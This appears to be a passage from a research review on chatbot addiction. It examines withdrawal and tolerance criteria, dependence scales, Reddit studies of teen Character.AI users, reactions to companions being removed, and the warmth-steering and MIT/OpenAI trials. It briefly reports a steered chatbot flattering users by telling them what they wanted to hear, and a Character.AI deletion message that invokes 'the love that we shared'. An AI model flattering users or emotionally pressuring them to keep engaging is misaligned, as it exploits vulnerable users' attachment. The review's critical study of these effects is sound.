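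Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, avoided much of this problem by asking 51 Durham University students to give up social networking sites for a week but keep their phones and messaging apps. Craving did not rise. Among the 35 students who answered enough questions about their mood, negative feelings and boredom fell somewhat, but so did positive feelings. Students with more symptoms of problematic use did not react differently, although withdrawal should affect them most.

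Other experiments have given conflicting results. Wadsley and Ihssen describe one by Stieger and Lewetz in which a week without social media increased craving and boredom, and about 60 percent of participants lapsed at least once. In another, by Turel and colleagues, stress fell during abstinence, most of all in problematic users, whereas a withdrawal syndrome would raise stress most in those users.

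*Short-term abstinence effects across potential behavioral addictions* (Fernandez, Kuss and Griffiths, 2020) reviewed abstinence experiments. According to *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, the review found that people felt better and less stressed on the whole, but also had more boredom and craving. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) meta-analyzed randomized trials to find out whether taking a break from social media improves well-being.

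However, average well-being is a poor measure of withdrawal. If nine people gain half a point on a scale and the tenth loses three points, the average rises by 0.15 points. To detect a loss like this, a trial would need to recruit enough people with problematic use and report their results separately.

Expectations may also distort these trials, because people who give up social media know they are doing so and may expect to feel better or worse. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* argues that this makes participants who carry on as usual a weak comparison group, and the study gave its comparison group an alternative activity instead.

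### Craving, boredom and missing friends

People can crave an activity, or strongly desire it, without being deprived of it. In Killer and colleagues' experiment, craving was about as high in the week of free play as in the week without it. King and colleagues cite another study in which problem gamers still craved gaming after a 30-minute session. *Dimensionality of Cognitions in Behavioral Addiction* found that 91 percent of 222 gamblers who were cutting down or stopping reported cravings, but that doesn't show that stopping caused the cravings.

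People get bored when they lose a pastime and have nothing to replace it, and any absorbing alternative should ease that boredom. Missing friends is a separate cause of discomfort. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* notes that people who leave social media can lose information, help and news of their offline communities. Some of the gamers King and colleagues studied felt that they were missing out only when their friends were playing. Seeing those friends elsewhere should ease their discomfort.

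Starzec and colleagues' second condition, that withdrawal ends when play resumes, can't distinguish withdrawal from boredom or missing friends, because returning to a game also relieves boredom and reunites a player with friends. A better test would first offer the person another enjoyable activity, or another way to reach the same people, and see whether the distress remains. With a companion chatbot, the company and the activity are the same, so users' distress when a provider changes or removes the chatbot is especially hard to classify.

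The usual criteria for social media addiction can classify ordinary friendship as an addiction. Wadsley and Ihssen cite a study by Satchell and colleagues, who reworded those criteria to ask about spending time with friends in person. In that study, 69 percent of participants met the criteria for addiction to their friends.

### Signs of engagement and signs of addiction

The psychologists Charlton and Danforth tried to find out which of these signs, if any, contented gaming enthusiasts share with people in trouble with gaming. Like Griffiths, they started from Brown's criteria for addiction. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together.

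The answers formed two groups. According to *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction*, this distinction was later used to separate "peripheral" criteria, which seem to indicate high engagement, from "core" criteria, which seem to indicate addiction. Tolerance is a peripheral criterion, along with salience and mood modification, while withdrawal is a core criterion, along with relapse, conflict and problems.

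According to *Predicting Video Game Addiction Through the Dimensions of Consumer Video Game Engagement*, Charlton and Danforth's addicted players played for about twice as many hours a week as the highly engaged ones.

Researchers have since used the distinction to classify gamers. *Gaming addiction, problematic gaming and engaged gaming* classified gamers as addicted if they met all four core criteria, and as engaged if they met all three peripheral criteria but at most one core criterion. Someone who thinks about a game all day, plays more and more, and uses it to cheer up therefore counts as engaged unless they also meet at least two core criteria.

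Factor analysis shows which answers go together but not why. Players may report both withdrawal and conflict because both result from addiction, or because their families keep interrupting the game and the interruptions make them irritable.

### What experts on gaming disorder think

Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues, in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see how the others voted, and vote again until opinions agree or stop changing. The 29 experts, nearly all with clinical experience, rated each sign for three purposes: whether it is a feature of gaming disorder, separates the disorder from normal gaming, and predicts that the problem will last. The panel accepted a sign for a given purpose if at least 80 percent rated it very or extremely important, and rejected it if 20 percent or fewer did.

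| Sign | Feature of the disorder | Separates it from normal gaming | Predicts persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or opportunity | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Failed attempts to control gaming | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Continuing despite known problems | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Loss of other interests | 83% | 55% | 59% |
| Preoccupation | 76% | 31% | 31% |
| Craving | 69% | 38% | 45% |
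| Withdrawal | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gaming to escape bad moods | 24% | 10% | 31% |
| Deceiving others about gaming | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Tolerance | 7% | 10% | 3% |

The panel accepted only the top three signs for all three purposes. It rejected tolerance for every purpose, and only one expert thought tolerance was important for predicting persistence. The experts did not agree about withdrawal, which nine of the 29 rated highly.

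Eleven of the experts belonged to WHO's advisory group on gaming disorder, and WHO's definition leaves out both signs. Their membership could have affected the result for withdrawal but hardly the result for tolerance. If all eleven voted against both signs, then half of the other 18 experts rated withdrawal highly, but at most three rated tolerance highly, which is still too few to avoid rejection. The exercise measured opinion, and Castro-Calvo and colleagues say it does not validate any set of criteria. Validation would require checking the signs against patients' diagnoses and later outcomes.

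The choice of criteria greatly affects how many people are classified as having gaming disorder. Castro-Calvo and colleagues cite a study of high-risk adolescents in Korea in which 32.4 percent met the American criteria and only 6.4 percent met WHO's. WHO's criteria leave out withdrawal and tolerance, but that can't explain the whole gap, because WHO also requires a person to show all of the features it lists.

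### The case for keeping both signs

Researchers who want to keep withdrawal as a criterion reply that it distinguishes disordered gamers from healthy ones. Starzec and colleagues cite several recent studies that found this, and argue that poor measurement has made withdrawal look like a weaker sign than it is. Charlton and Danforth's results support them on this point.

The best evidence for withdrawal and tolerance as signs of compulsive use comes from gambling. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* examined how the nine criteria were connected in a large sample of people seeking treatment. Withdrawal had the strongest connections to the other criteria in both men and women, and tolerance came second in men. *Dimensionality of Cognitions in Behavioral Addiction* reports that people with pathological gambling experience withdrawal, including restlessness, headaches and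 irritability, at levels comparable to those of people with alcohol use disorder.

These findings justify keeping withdrawal as one sign of gambling disorder. They are less informative about whether it could identify the disorder in the general population, because everyone in the network analysis was already seeking treatment. The criterion's wording may also strengthen its connection to other signs of lost control. Only people who have tried to cut down can meet it, so some of the connection may come from that attempt and not from the irritability.

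For the same reason, the gambling results don't transfer easily to other products. A gambler who quits may be facing debts and giving up hope of winning the money back, which could make anyone restless, but people who stop using a free app have neither problem. The case for treating tolerance as a sign of compulsive use transfers even less well, because an extra hour of play doesn't by itself do the damage that quadrupling a bet does.

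### Which signs should count most

Failed attempts to stop and continued use despite harm should count most. The gaming experts rated both favorably, and failed attempts are also prominent in gambling. In *Problematic Online Gaming and Gambling Among First-Year University Students*, almost all the students with disordered online gambling had tried and failed to control it. This evidence is partly circular because failed attempts are one of the criteria for the disorder, although a person can qualify without them.

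The attempt to stop must be the person's own, and preferably repeated. The social media users who slipped during Stieger and Lewetz's experiment were breaking a researcher's rule, which most people would find easier to excuse than breaking their own. Some people with a serious problem have never tried to stop, so an evaluator also needs to ask whether use has harmed their sleep, work or relationships, and whether they carried on after noticing the harm.

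Withdrawal should count for less, and mainly when the distress lasts for days and neither other activities nor other company relieves it. Merely missing the activity is weak evidence, as are long hours and escalation, although those last two are the easiest signs to measure. *The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder* notes that many intensive gamers develop neither the disorder nor other negative consequences. A sharp rise in hours is a reason to ask someone whether they have tried to cut down and what problems the activity is causing them.

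## What signs of addiction have been found among chatbot users?

Some chatbot users report all six of Griffiths's components of addiction, including repeated failures to stop. Some also say they kept using a chatbot after it had damaged their sleep, schoolwork or friendships. The evidence comes from questionnaires, Reddit posts and people's reactions when a company changed or removed a chatbot. It is reasonable evidence that some people use chatbots compulsively, but it doesn't show how many do, and attachment or loneliness could also explain much of it.

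### How researchers built the questionnaires

Vasiliu describes seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use and reports no clinical cut-off for any of them. For one, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, Yu and colleagues modeled 11 statements on the proposed American criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested them on 1,040 adults in Taiwan. People gave consistent answers when they took it twice, and those who used ChatGPT for longer or were more depressed scored higher. These standard checks show that the questionnaire measures something stable, but not that it measures a disorder.

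Hu and colleagues wrote a shorter scale for conversational AI, with six statements that roughly follow Griffiths's components and are rated from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Later studies reworded it to cover all generative AI. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* quotes a statement about having tried to cut down without success, and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes one about an urge to use AI more and more. Both studies averaged the six ratings into a single score, which hides the difference between those two statements. Someone who gives a 5 to salience, mood modification and tolerance and a 1 to everything else sounds like an enthusiast, but averages 3, the same as someone who gives a 3 to all six and may be having some trouble stopping.

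The Conversational AI Dependence Scale has 20 statements in four separate groups. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*. They first asked 64 Chinese students how dependent they felt on conversational AI, and interviewed the 31 who rated themselves above the group's average of 7.88 out of 9. They drafted 51 statements from the interviews and older questionnaires, gave them to several hundred other students, and used factor analysis to choose the final 20 and sort them into groups. They then confirmed the four groups in a new sample of 687 students, and compared 892 students' scores with other measures of their health and relationships.

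| Part of the scale | Correlation with depression | Correlation with sleep problems | Correlation with difficulties in friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Mood modification | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Negative impact | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

"Uncontrollability" is a misleading name, because this part of the scale largely combines salience and tolerance. If we read it that way, the results resemble Charlton and Danforth's division between signs of engagement and signs of addiction in gamers. Salience, tolerance and mood modification went together, and were less strongly linked to depression and poor sleep than withdrawal and negative impact, which also went together. This is some evidence that the distinction also applies to chatbot users.

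However, the high correlations with friendship difficulties arise partly because both questionnaires cover damage to relationships. The withdrawal statements are also ambiguous. They concern unpleasant feelings when a network failure, a time limit or a server crash cuts the student off. These students used AI largely for finding information, writing, translating and studying, so a student who wasn't addicted could still be upset at losing access the night before an essay was due.

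Chen and colleagues conclude that dependence among students is relatively high, but they set no cut-off for dependence, so "high" has no clinical meaning here. The 687 students averaged 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. With a cut-off at the midpoint, more than half of them would probably have counted as dependent.

### Cut-offs and labels

In *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,484 Chinese schoolchildren with a questionnaire adapted from one on smartphone addiction. They used a statistical method to sort the children into groups with similar answers, and found that 7.2 percent belonged to a high-scoring group. A score of 20.5 out of 32 best separated this group from the others. But the group and the score come from the same eight answers, so the cut-off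 would separate them well whatever the answers meant. A clinical cut-off needs a reference measure, such as an interview in which a clinician judges who has a disorder without seeing the questionnaire scores. The study had no such measure, so Wang and colleagues call their cut-off descriptive and say that it is not for diagnosis.

They make a similar criticism of the best-known figures for adolescents. Huang and colleagues surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart, and classified 17 percent and then 24 percent as dependent on AI, using a threshold that nobody had formally validated. About a quarter fewer participants took the second survey, so part of the increase could reflect who dropped out. Vasiliu cites a higher figure, 33 percent, from a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe. These studies used different questionnaires, cut-offs and populations, and their figures cover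 AI tools of all kinds, so none estimates how many companion users have a problem.

Studies also often measure something other than what they set out to study. Dagnino and colleagues compared the stated subject of each study in their review with the questions it used. Six studies were framed around emotional dependence, the kind most relevant to companions. Only one of them used questions that clearly measured it, while four measured behavioral addiction and one used a mixture. Of the seven studies framed around cognitive overreliance, only two used questions that matched their stated subject.

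Some of the questions have little to do with chatbot addiction. One widely reused "dependence" scale asks about feeling vulnerable, wanting outside approval and fearing becoming obsolete, so it may measure career anxiety more than AI use. Another study used seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction. A third added together participants' responses to statements about using ChatGPT involuntarily, finding it like an intimate friend, and preferring it for finding information, so a high total could mean compulsive use, attachment or satisfaction with a search tool.

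Almost all 37 studies in the review relied on surveys, and most surveyed people only once. Depression had the most consistent link to measures of addictive use, with a positive correlation in all four studies that examined it. Surveying people once can't show whether depressed people turn to chatbots, whether heavy use makes people depressed, or whether something else causes both.

### What users write on Reddit

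Reddit posts describe experiences that a questionnaire might not cover. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines posts from a forum for users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. The researchers searched for posts containing terms such as "addict", "attach", "quit" and "unhealthy", used a language model to find those by users who said or implied that they were 13 to 17, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher then coded the posts using Griffiths's six components of addiction and discussed the coding decisions with the team.

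Namvarpour and colleagues report the share of posts containing each theme within a component, but not the share for the component as a whole. Since one post can contain several themes, their figures give only a range for most components. The lower figure below assumes that the themes overlap completely, and the higher figure assumes that they never overlap.

| Component | Most common theme | Share of the 318 posts |
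|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 19–54% |
| Salience | Attachment to the characters | 14–45% |
| Withdrawal | Distress or anger over updates | 7–10% |
| Relapse | Quitting and later returning | 5% |
| Tolerance | Use that began innocently and grew | 4–6% |
| Mood modification | Using the chatbot to feel better | 4% |

The most important result is that in 60 posts, teenagers recognized that their use was excessive and were frustrated that they couldn't stop. Forty posts described neglecting responsibilities, friends or self-care, and 15 described a relapse. One teenager had skipped classes to use the app and asked how to stop. These posts describe lost control and harm, which enthusiasm alone doesn't explain.

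The evidence for drug-like signs, such as withdrawal and tolerance, is weaker. Most of the posts classified as withdrawal were complaints about changes to the site, and only five described thinking about the characters after quitting. Only five of the posts classified as tolerance described needing more time or deeper involvement to stay satisfied. Mood modification looks rare mainly because the researchers counted another 39 posts, about using Character.AI to cope with stress or distress, as reasons for using the app rather than as signs of addiction.

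Shen and colleagues collected 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and identified three types of addictive use. In "escapist roleplay", people lose themselves in stories; with a "pseudosocial companion", the chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner; and in an "epistemic rabbit hole", people keep asking one question after another. Several cases involved sexual content. The types may need different remedies, which is a good reason not to treat every heavy user as lonely or in love. Replacing the chatbot with another activity, for example, seemed more helpful for people absorbed in roleplay.

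The study is less convincing as proof that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. Shen and colleagues looked for forums with posts that fitted Griffiths's definition of addiction, then ranked the posts by similarity to phrases such as "addiction", so they were bound to find symptoms resembling those in the addiction literature.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 interactions between a person and a chatbot from 248,830 posts on seven forums about AI companions, without searching for the language of addiction. They used a language model to infer the chatbot's role, the benefits and harms the user perceived, and any signs of addiction. Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38 percent), while those acting as coaches were more often associated with disruption to the user's life (25 percent). If this holds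 up, regulators who focused only on romantic chatbots would miss part of the problem.

But a model inferred each of these labels from a short text. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced tolerance in Griffiths's framework with "attachment to chatbot". They describe this as escalating use, but a person can be deeply attached to a companion without using it more than before. The study also isn't fully independent of the one on teenagers, because both draw on the Character.AI forum. An anxious post that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to a forum about AI boyfriends matches, almost word for word, one that Namvarpour and colleagues present as a teenager's, although the latter say they paraphrased all their excerpts.

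None of these studies can show how common addiction is among companion users, which would require a representative sample and a sound way to decide who has a problem. Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts that mentioned a problem, so nearly everyone in their sample reports one. Dividing their 291 accounts by the forum's 2.5 million members doesn't give a reliable rate either (about 0.01 percent), because most people with a problem never post about it and many members may no longer use the app. Agarwal and colleagues took a broader sample, but they kept only popular posts from the Character.AI forum, and moving stories about heartbreak may attract more votes than accounts of ordinary chats.

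### When a companion disappears

Companies sometimes remove a companion or change its behavior for many users at once. These events are informative because the users didn't choose them, unlike a decision to quit.

In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. According to Vasiliu, a study of a Replika forum found that users responded with grief, anger, distress and a sense of loss. Many had described relying on their Replika to cope with loneliness, trauma or unmet needs. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal and infers that erotic role-play raised the risk of compulsive use. The reactions show how much the feature mattered to the people who posted, but not how most users reacted or whether those in distress had ever lost control of their use.

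Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. The three Reddit collections all end before then, but the teenagers' posts show how some reacted to earlier changes. One grieved over deleted characters but admitted that the dependence had been unhealthy. Another couldn't sleep before an expected update, fearing that a virtual lover would be gone by morning. Namvarpour and colleagues also found that restrictive changes were a common reason for using the app less or leaving it. The 2025 limits may therefore have upset some teenagers and helped some quit, possibly including some of those they upset.

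OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a general assistant, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, it restored the model to paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend or partner. Others missed its writing style or had built their work around it, and those complaints are not evidence of addiction or attachment.

Grief and withdrawal can look alike. Both can involve low mood, irritability, poor sleep, constant thoughts about what is missing and a strong wish to have it back, and getting it back relieves both. The return of GPT-4o would have pleased a grieving user, a compulsive user and a customer who simply preferred the old product.

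Some details in the posts suggest grief rather than withdrawal. A smoker in withdrawal can usually get relief from another brand of cigarettes, but a bereaved person doesn't want a replacement. Some of the teenagers tried similar apps and still missed the character they had left. One who had deleted Character.AI felt guilty, as if they had abandoned the characters, and people who quit smoking don't usually feel that way about cigarettes. Fear the night before an update can't be withdrawal either, because the person hasn't lost anything yet.

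These clues aren't decisive. Another app may be unsatisfying because it has no record of months of conversation, and gamblers can have a favorite machine. The company's wording may also encourage users to feel they are ending a relationship. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message warning people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared".

A better test would follow people for several weeks after a chatbot is removed, to distinguish withdrawal from grief. Withdrawal should be worst in people who had already tried and failed to cut down, and another chatbot of similar quality should ease it. Grief should depend more on how close the person felt to the particular character, even if they had spent only half an hour a day with it.

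### Would any popular activity produce addicts?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, found at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and argue that researchers are repeating an old mistake. If researchers replace the drug in those criteria with any popular activity, they will always find some people who qualify as addicted. The study in which most participants qualified as addicted to their friends had the same problem. According to The Psychologist, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995, when he posted satirical criteria for it.

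Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues don't rule out chatbot addiction, but they ask for convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning, which they say existing research doesn't provide. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, also see existing scales' reliance on symptoms of behavioral addiction as a conceptual limitation. Vasiliu warns of the same circularity that Billieux and colleagues saw in earlier research on behavioral addictions.

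Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful, and they offer users' accounts as the missing evidence. These accounts answer part of the criticism. A teenager who skips classes, regrets it and can't stop is describing impaired control and a negative consequence without being prompted by a questionnaire. But the accounts are unverified, nobody interviewed the writers to check for other explanations, and several of them had mental health problems before they started using chatbots. The accounts are good evidence that some people need help, but they only weakly support a new diagnosis.

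How long such problems last also matters. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study of several behavioral addictions in which excessive involvement was often temporary. A Reddit post shows how someone felt on one day, perhaps one of their worst. If most people who write such posts recover within a few months without help, "addiction" is a poor description of what happened to them.

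### Attachment and coping as alternative explanations

Attachment explains some of the evidence better than addiction does. Namvarpour told Drexel University that leaving a chatbot can feel like distancing yourself from something meaningful, not just stopping a habit. Studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed link emotional dependence on AI to loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot. On this view, constantly thinking about a companion and missing it become a problem mainly if the bond crowds out relationships with other people, as in the 24 posts in which teenagers described losing relationships or becoming more isolated.

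A third possibility is that people use chatbots to cope with problems they already have. In Huang and colleagues' study of adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety and depression. Using AI for escape or company partly explained the link, but using it for fun or practical tasks didn't. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, although the questions about dependence came from a smartphone addiction scale.

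If heavy use is a way of coping, it should fall when life improves, and some of the teenagers did use Character.AI less once they had renewed their offline lives. The contented gamer in Griffiths's case study also played less after he found a job and a girlfriend. But heavy use can be both a way of coping and an addiction. Many people with gambling problems also gamble to escape bad moods, and a habit that begins as a comfort can persist after the trouble has passed.

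Fröbel, Louis and Kenning surveyed 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions* (2026). In both groups, people with less control over their use scored higher on pathological use, and the link was stronger among lonely people. Using the chatbot to improve one's mood had no significant link to poor control after accounting for how strongly people preferred the chatbot to other relationships. This suggests that seeking comfort from a chatbot isn't a warning sign in itself. This is uncertain, however, because preference and poor control were so closely related (0.88 and 0.95 in the two groups) that the questions may hardly have distinguished them.

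Many users also report benefits. Agarwal and colleagues extracted 11,245 perceived benefits and 10,852 perceived harms, and 73 percent of the interactions involved some form of support. These figures count mentions, not people or how badly someone was hurt, and a model instructed to look for both benefits and harms will tend to find both, so the similar totals don't mean that the two cancel out. The benefits can still be substantial. One teenager who had dropped out of school at 15 and seen many therapists saw no reason to keep going before finding Character.AI.

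The effect of a chatbot probably also depends on what a person uses it for. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), which followed users for six months, found that the link between ChatGPT use and well-being varied with the type of use, including whether it was social or task-focused. Studies that group companion users with people who want homework help could therefore miss both benefits and harms.

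The right kind of help depends on which of the three explanations applies. Limits on use make most sense for someone who wants to stop and can't. Suddenly cutting off someone who is attached to a chatbot could cause harm, so a gradual ending may be kinder. Changing the relationship may also be enough, as it seems to have been for the man who replaced his five virtual lovers with two sisterly figures. Someone who is using a chatbot to cope with loneliness or depression needs help with those problems, and taking the chatbot away could leave them with less support.

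## What have controlled experiments on companion chatbots found?

Unlike surveys and Reddit posts, controlled experiments can show whether a chatbot changes its users. They have found that warmer chatbots make people somewhat more attached, and that certain replies to a goodbye keep people chatting longer. No experiment has shown that a chatbot causes addiction, but the trials have been too small and too short to rule it out.

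### "Wanting" and "liking"

The largest trials draw on an idea from drug research. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan proposed that wanting a drug and liking it depend on different brain processes. As they explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), dopamine systems drive the wanting but not the pleasure. Drug use makes these systems lastingly oversensitive in some vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more without liking it any better. This would explain how someone can crave a drug they barely enjoy.

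Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" to mean the pull of a reward or of things associated with it. The quotation marks distinguish this pull from an ordinary conscious wish, because a person can feel it without having any goal in mind. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links "wanting" in gamblers to the anticipation of a reward and "liking" to their reaction when the result is known.

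The theory suggests looking for chatbot users who want to use the chatbot more and more while enjoying it less. Either change alone means little, because people also enjoy things less when they get bored and want them more when they grow fond of them.

### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that looked for this pattern in 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

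Kirk and colleagues controlled how much the chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and used them to train another list of numbers, v, known as a steering vector. During each conversation, they multiplied v by a number, λ, and added the result to the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A positive λ made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user. A negative λ made it formal and distant, and zero left it unchanged. They randomly assigned each participant one of five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

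Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

Steering has an advantage over written instructions because users can't easily talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner. But λ affected flattery as well as warmth. In the team's own tests, higher values made the model much more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which may account for some of the effects.

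| Outcome | Warm chatbots (λ above 0) compared with distant ones (λ below 0) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer chatbots |
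| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |
| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier health |

The first four outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, so the effects are modest. With each session, people rated warm chatbots 0.17 points less engaging and distant chatbots 0.19 points more engaging. About half of the warm chatbots' lost advantage therefore came from people finding the distant ones more engaging over time.

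Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress" and treat it as a sign of "wanting". It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, but the increase came mainly from the final week. In earlier weeks, participants knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but in the fourth week they were losing it for good, along with a paid daily activity in a study that 93 percent of them said they had enjoyed. The increase may reflect the ending itself rather than a steadily growing attachment, and sadness at a last conversation does not amount to withdrawal.

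The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting in the everyday sense. Talking about emotional topics raised this intention by 7.5 points compared with talking about politics. In the single-session trial, neither warmth nor emotional topics significantly affected it a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate the warmth of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model had a warmth equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment.

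In a four-week trial, warm chatbots briefly improved people's mood, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health. The trial combined standard questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth had no significant effect on either. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Every participant used a chatbot, so neither comparison shows what would have happened without one.

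At the end of the multi-week trial, participants learned that the researchers were about to shut down the servers. They could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Forty-four percent said goodbye, even though it took extra time and their pay was fixed. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that about 28 percent said goodbye there. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the difference may not be due to the extra weeks.

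The goodbyes probably reflect some attachment, since people who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points versus 36). But people may also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than distant ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the most distant chatbot.

### Did 23 percent show signs of dependency?

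Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They sorted people into four groups by estimating whether each person's liking (ratings of how likable and engaging the chatbot was) and wanting (the weekly sadness rating) had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

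They describe the 23.0 percent of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of "dependency formation". The share alone is weak evidence of that, because chance would produce a larger one. Wanting rose in 68.2 percent of people and liking fell in 41.1 percent, so if the two were unrelated, about 28 percent of people (0.682 × 0.411) would be in this group. The actual share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. Wanting rose in 77 percent of the people whose liking rose, but in only 56 percent of those whose liking fell.

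The classification also used only the direction of each change. Someone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose by one point each counted the same as someone who had come to dislike the chatbot and dreaded losing it.

The better evidence comes from comparing people who were randomly assigned different chatbots. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. Their results imply that about 25 percent of people with a warm chatbot fell into the dependency group, compared with about 21 percent of people with a distant one. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points, and 1/0.043 is about 23, so one additional person fell into the dependency group for about every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a distant one.

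The number falls to 11 when warm chatbots discussing emotional topics are compared with distant ones discussing politics (shares of roughly 27 and 18 percent). This result is more convincing because the effect of warmth alone was only just statistically significant. It is also more relevant because companion chatbots usually combine warmth with personal conversation.

"Harm" is a misleading word here, however, because the measure counts people for whom one rating rose while another fell. In medicine, the same measure might count strokes caused by a drug. Some of the extra cases may also come from fading novelty. Warm chatbots started with higher ratings and had further to fall, so warmth could add people to the counted group without making anyone want the chatbot more. Sadness did rise slightly faster with warmer chatbots, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

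The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that warmth and emotional conversation can increase attachment within a month, but it doesn't show that anyone lost control. Kirk and colleagues note that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, and suggest that their results fit displacement better, meaning that chatbot use may take time away from healthier activities. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute therefore overstated the results when she presented them as "addiction-like patterns" in a talk summarized in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025).

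### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

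The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial, socialized less, and had more problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, and averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Although the trial was randomized, this finding is a correlation and, like the surveys, can't separate cause from effect.

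Adjusting for people's initial scores doesn't solve the problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial and OpenAI's analysis of conversations on its platform, notes that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. Some people might already have become attached by then, though most had not, since the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

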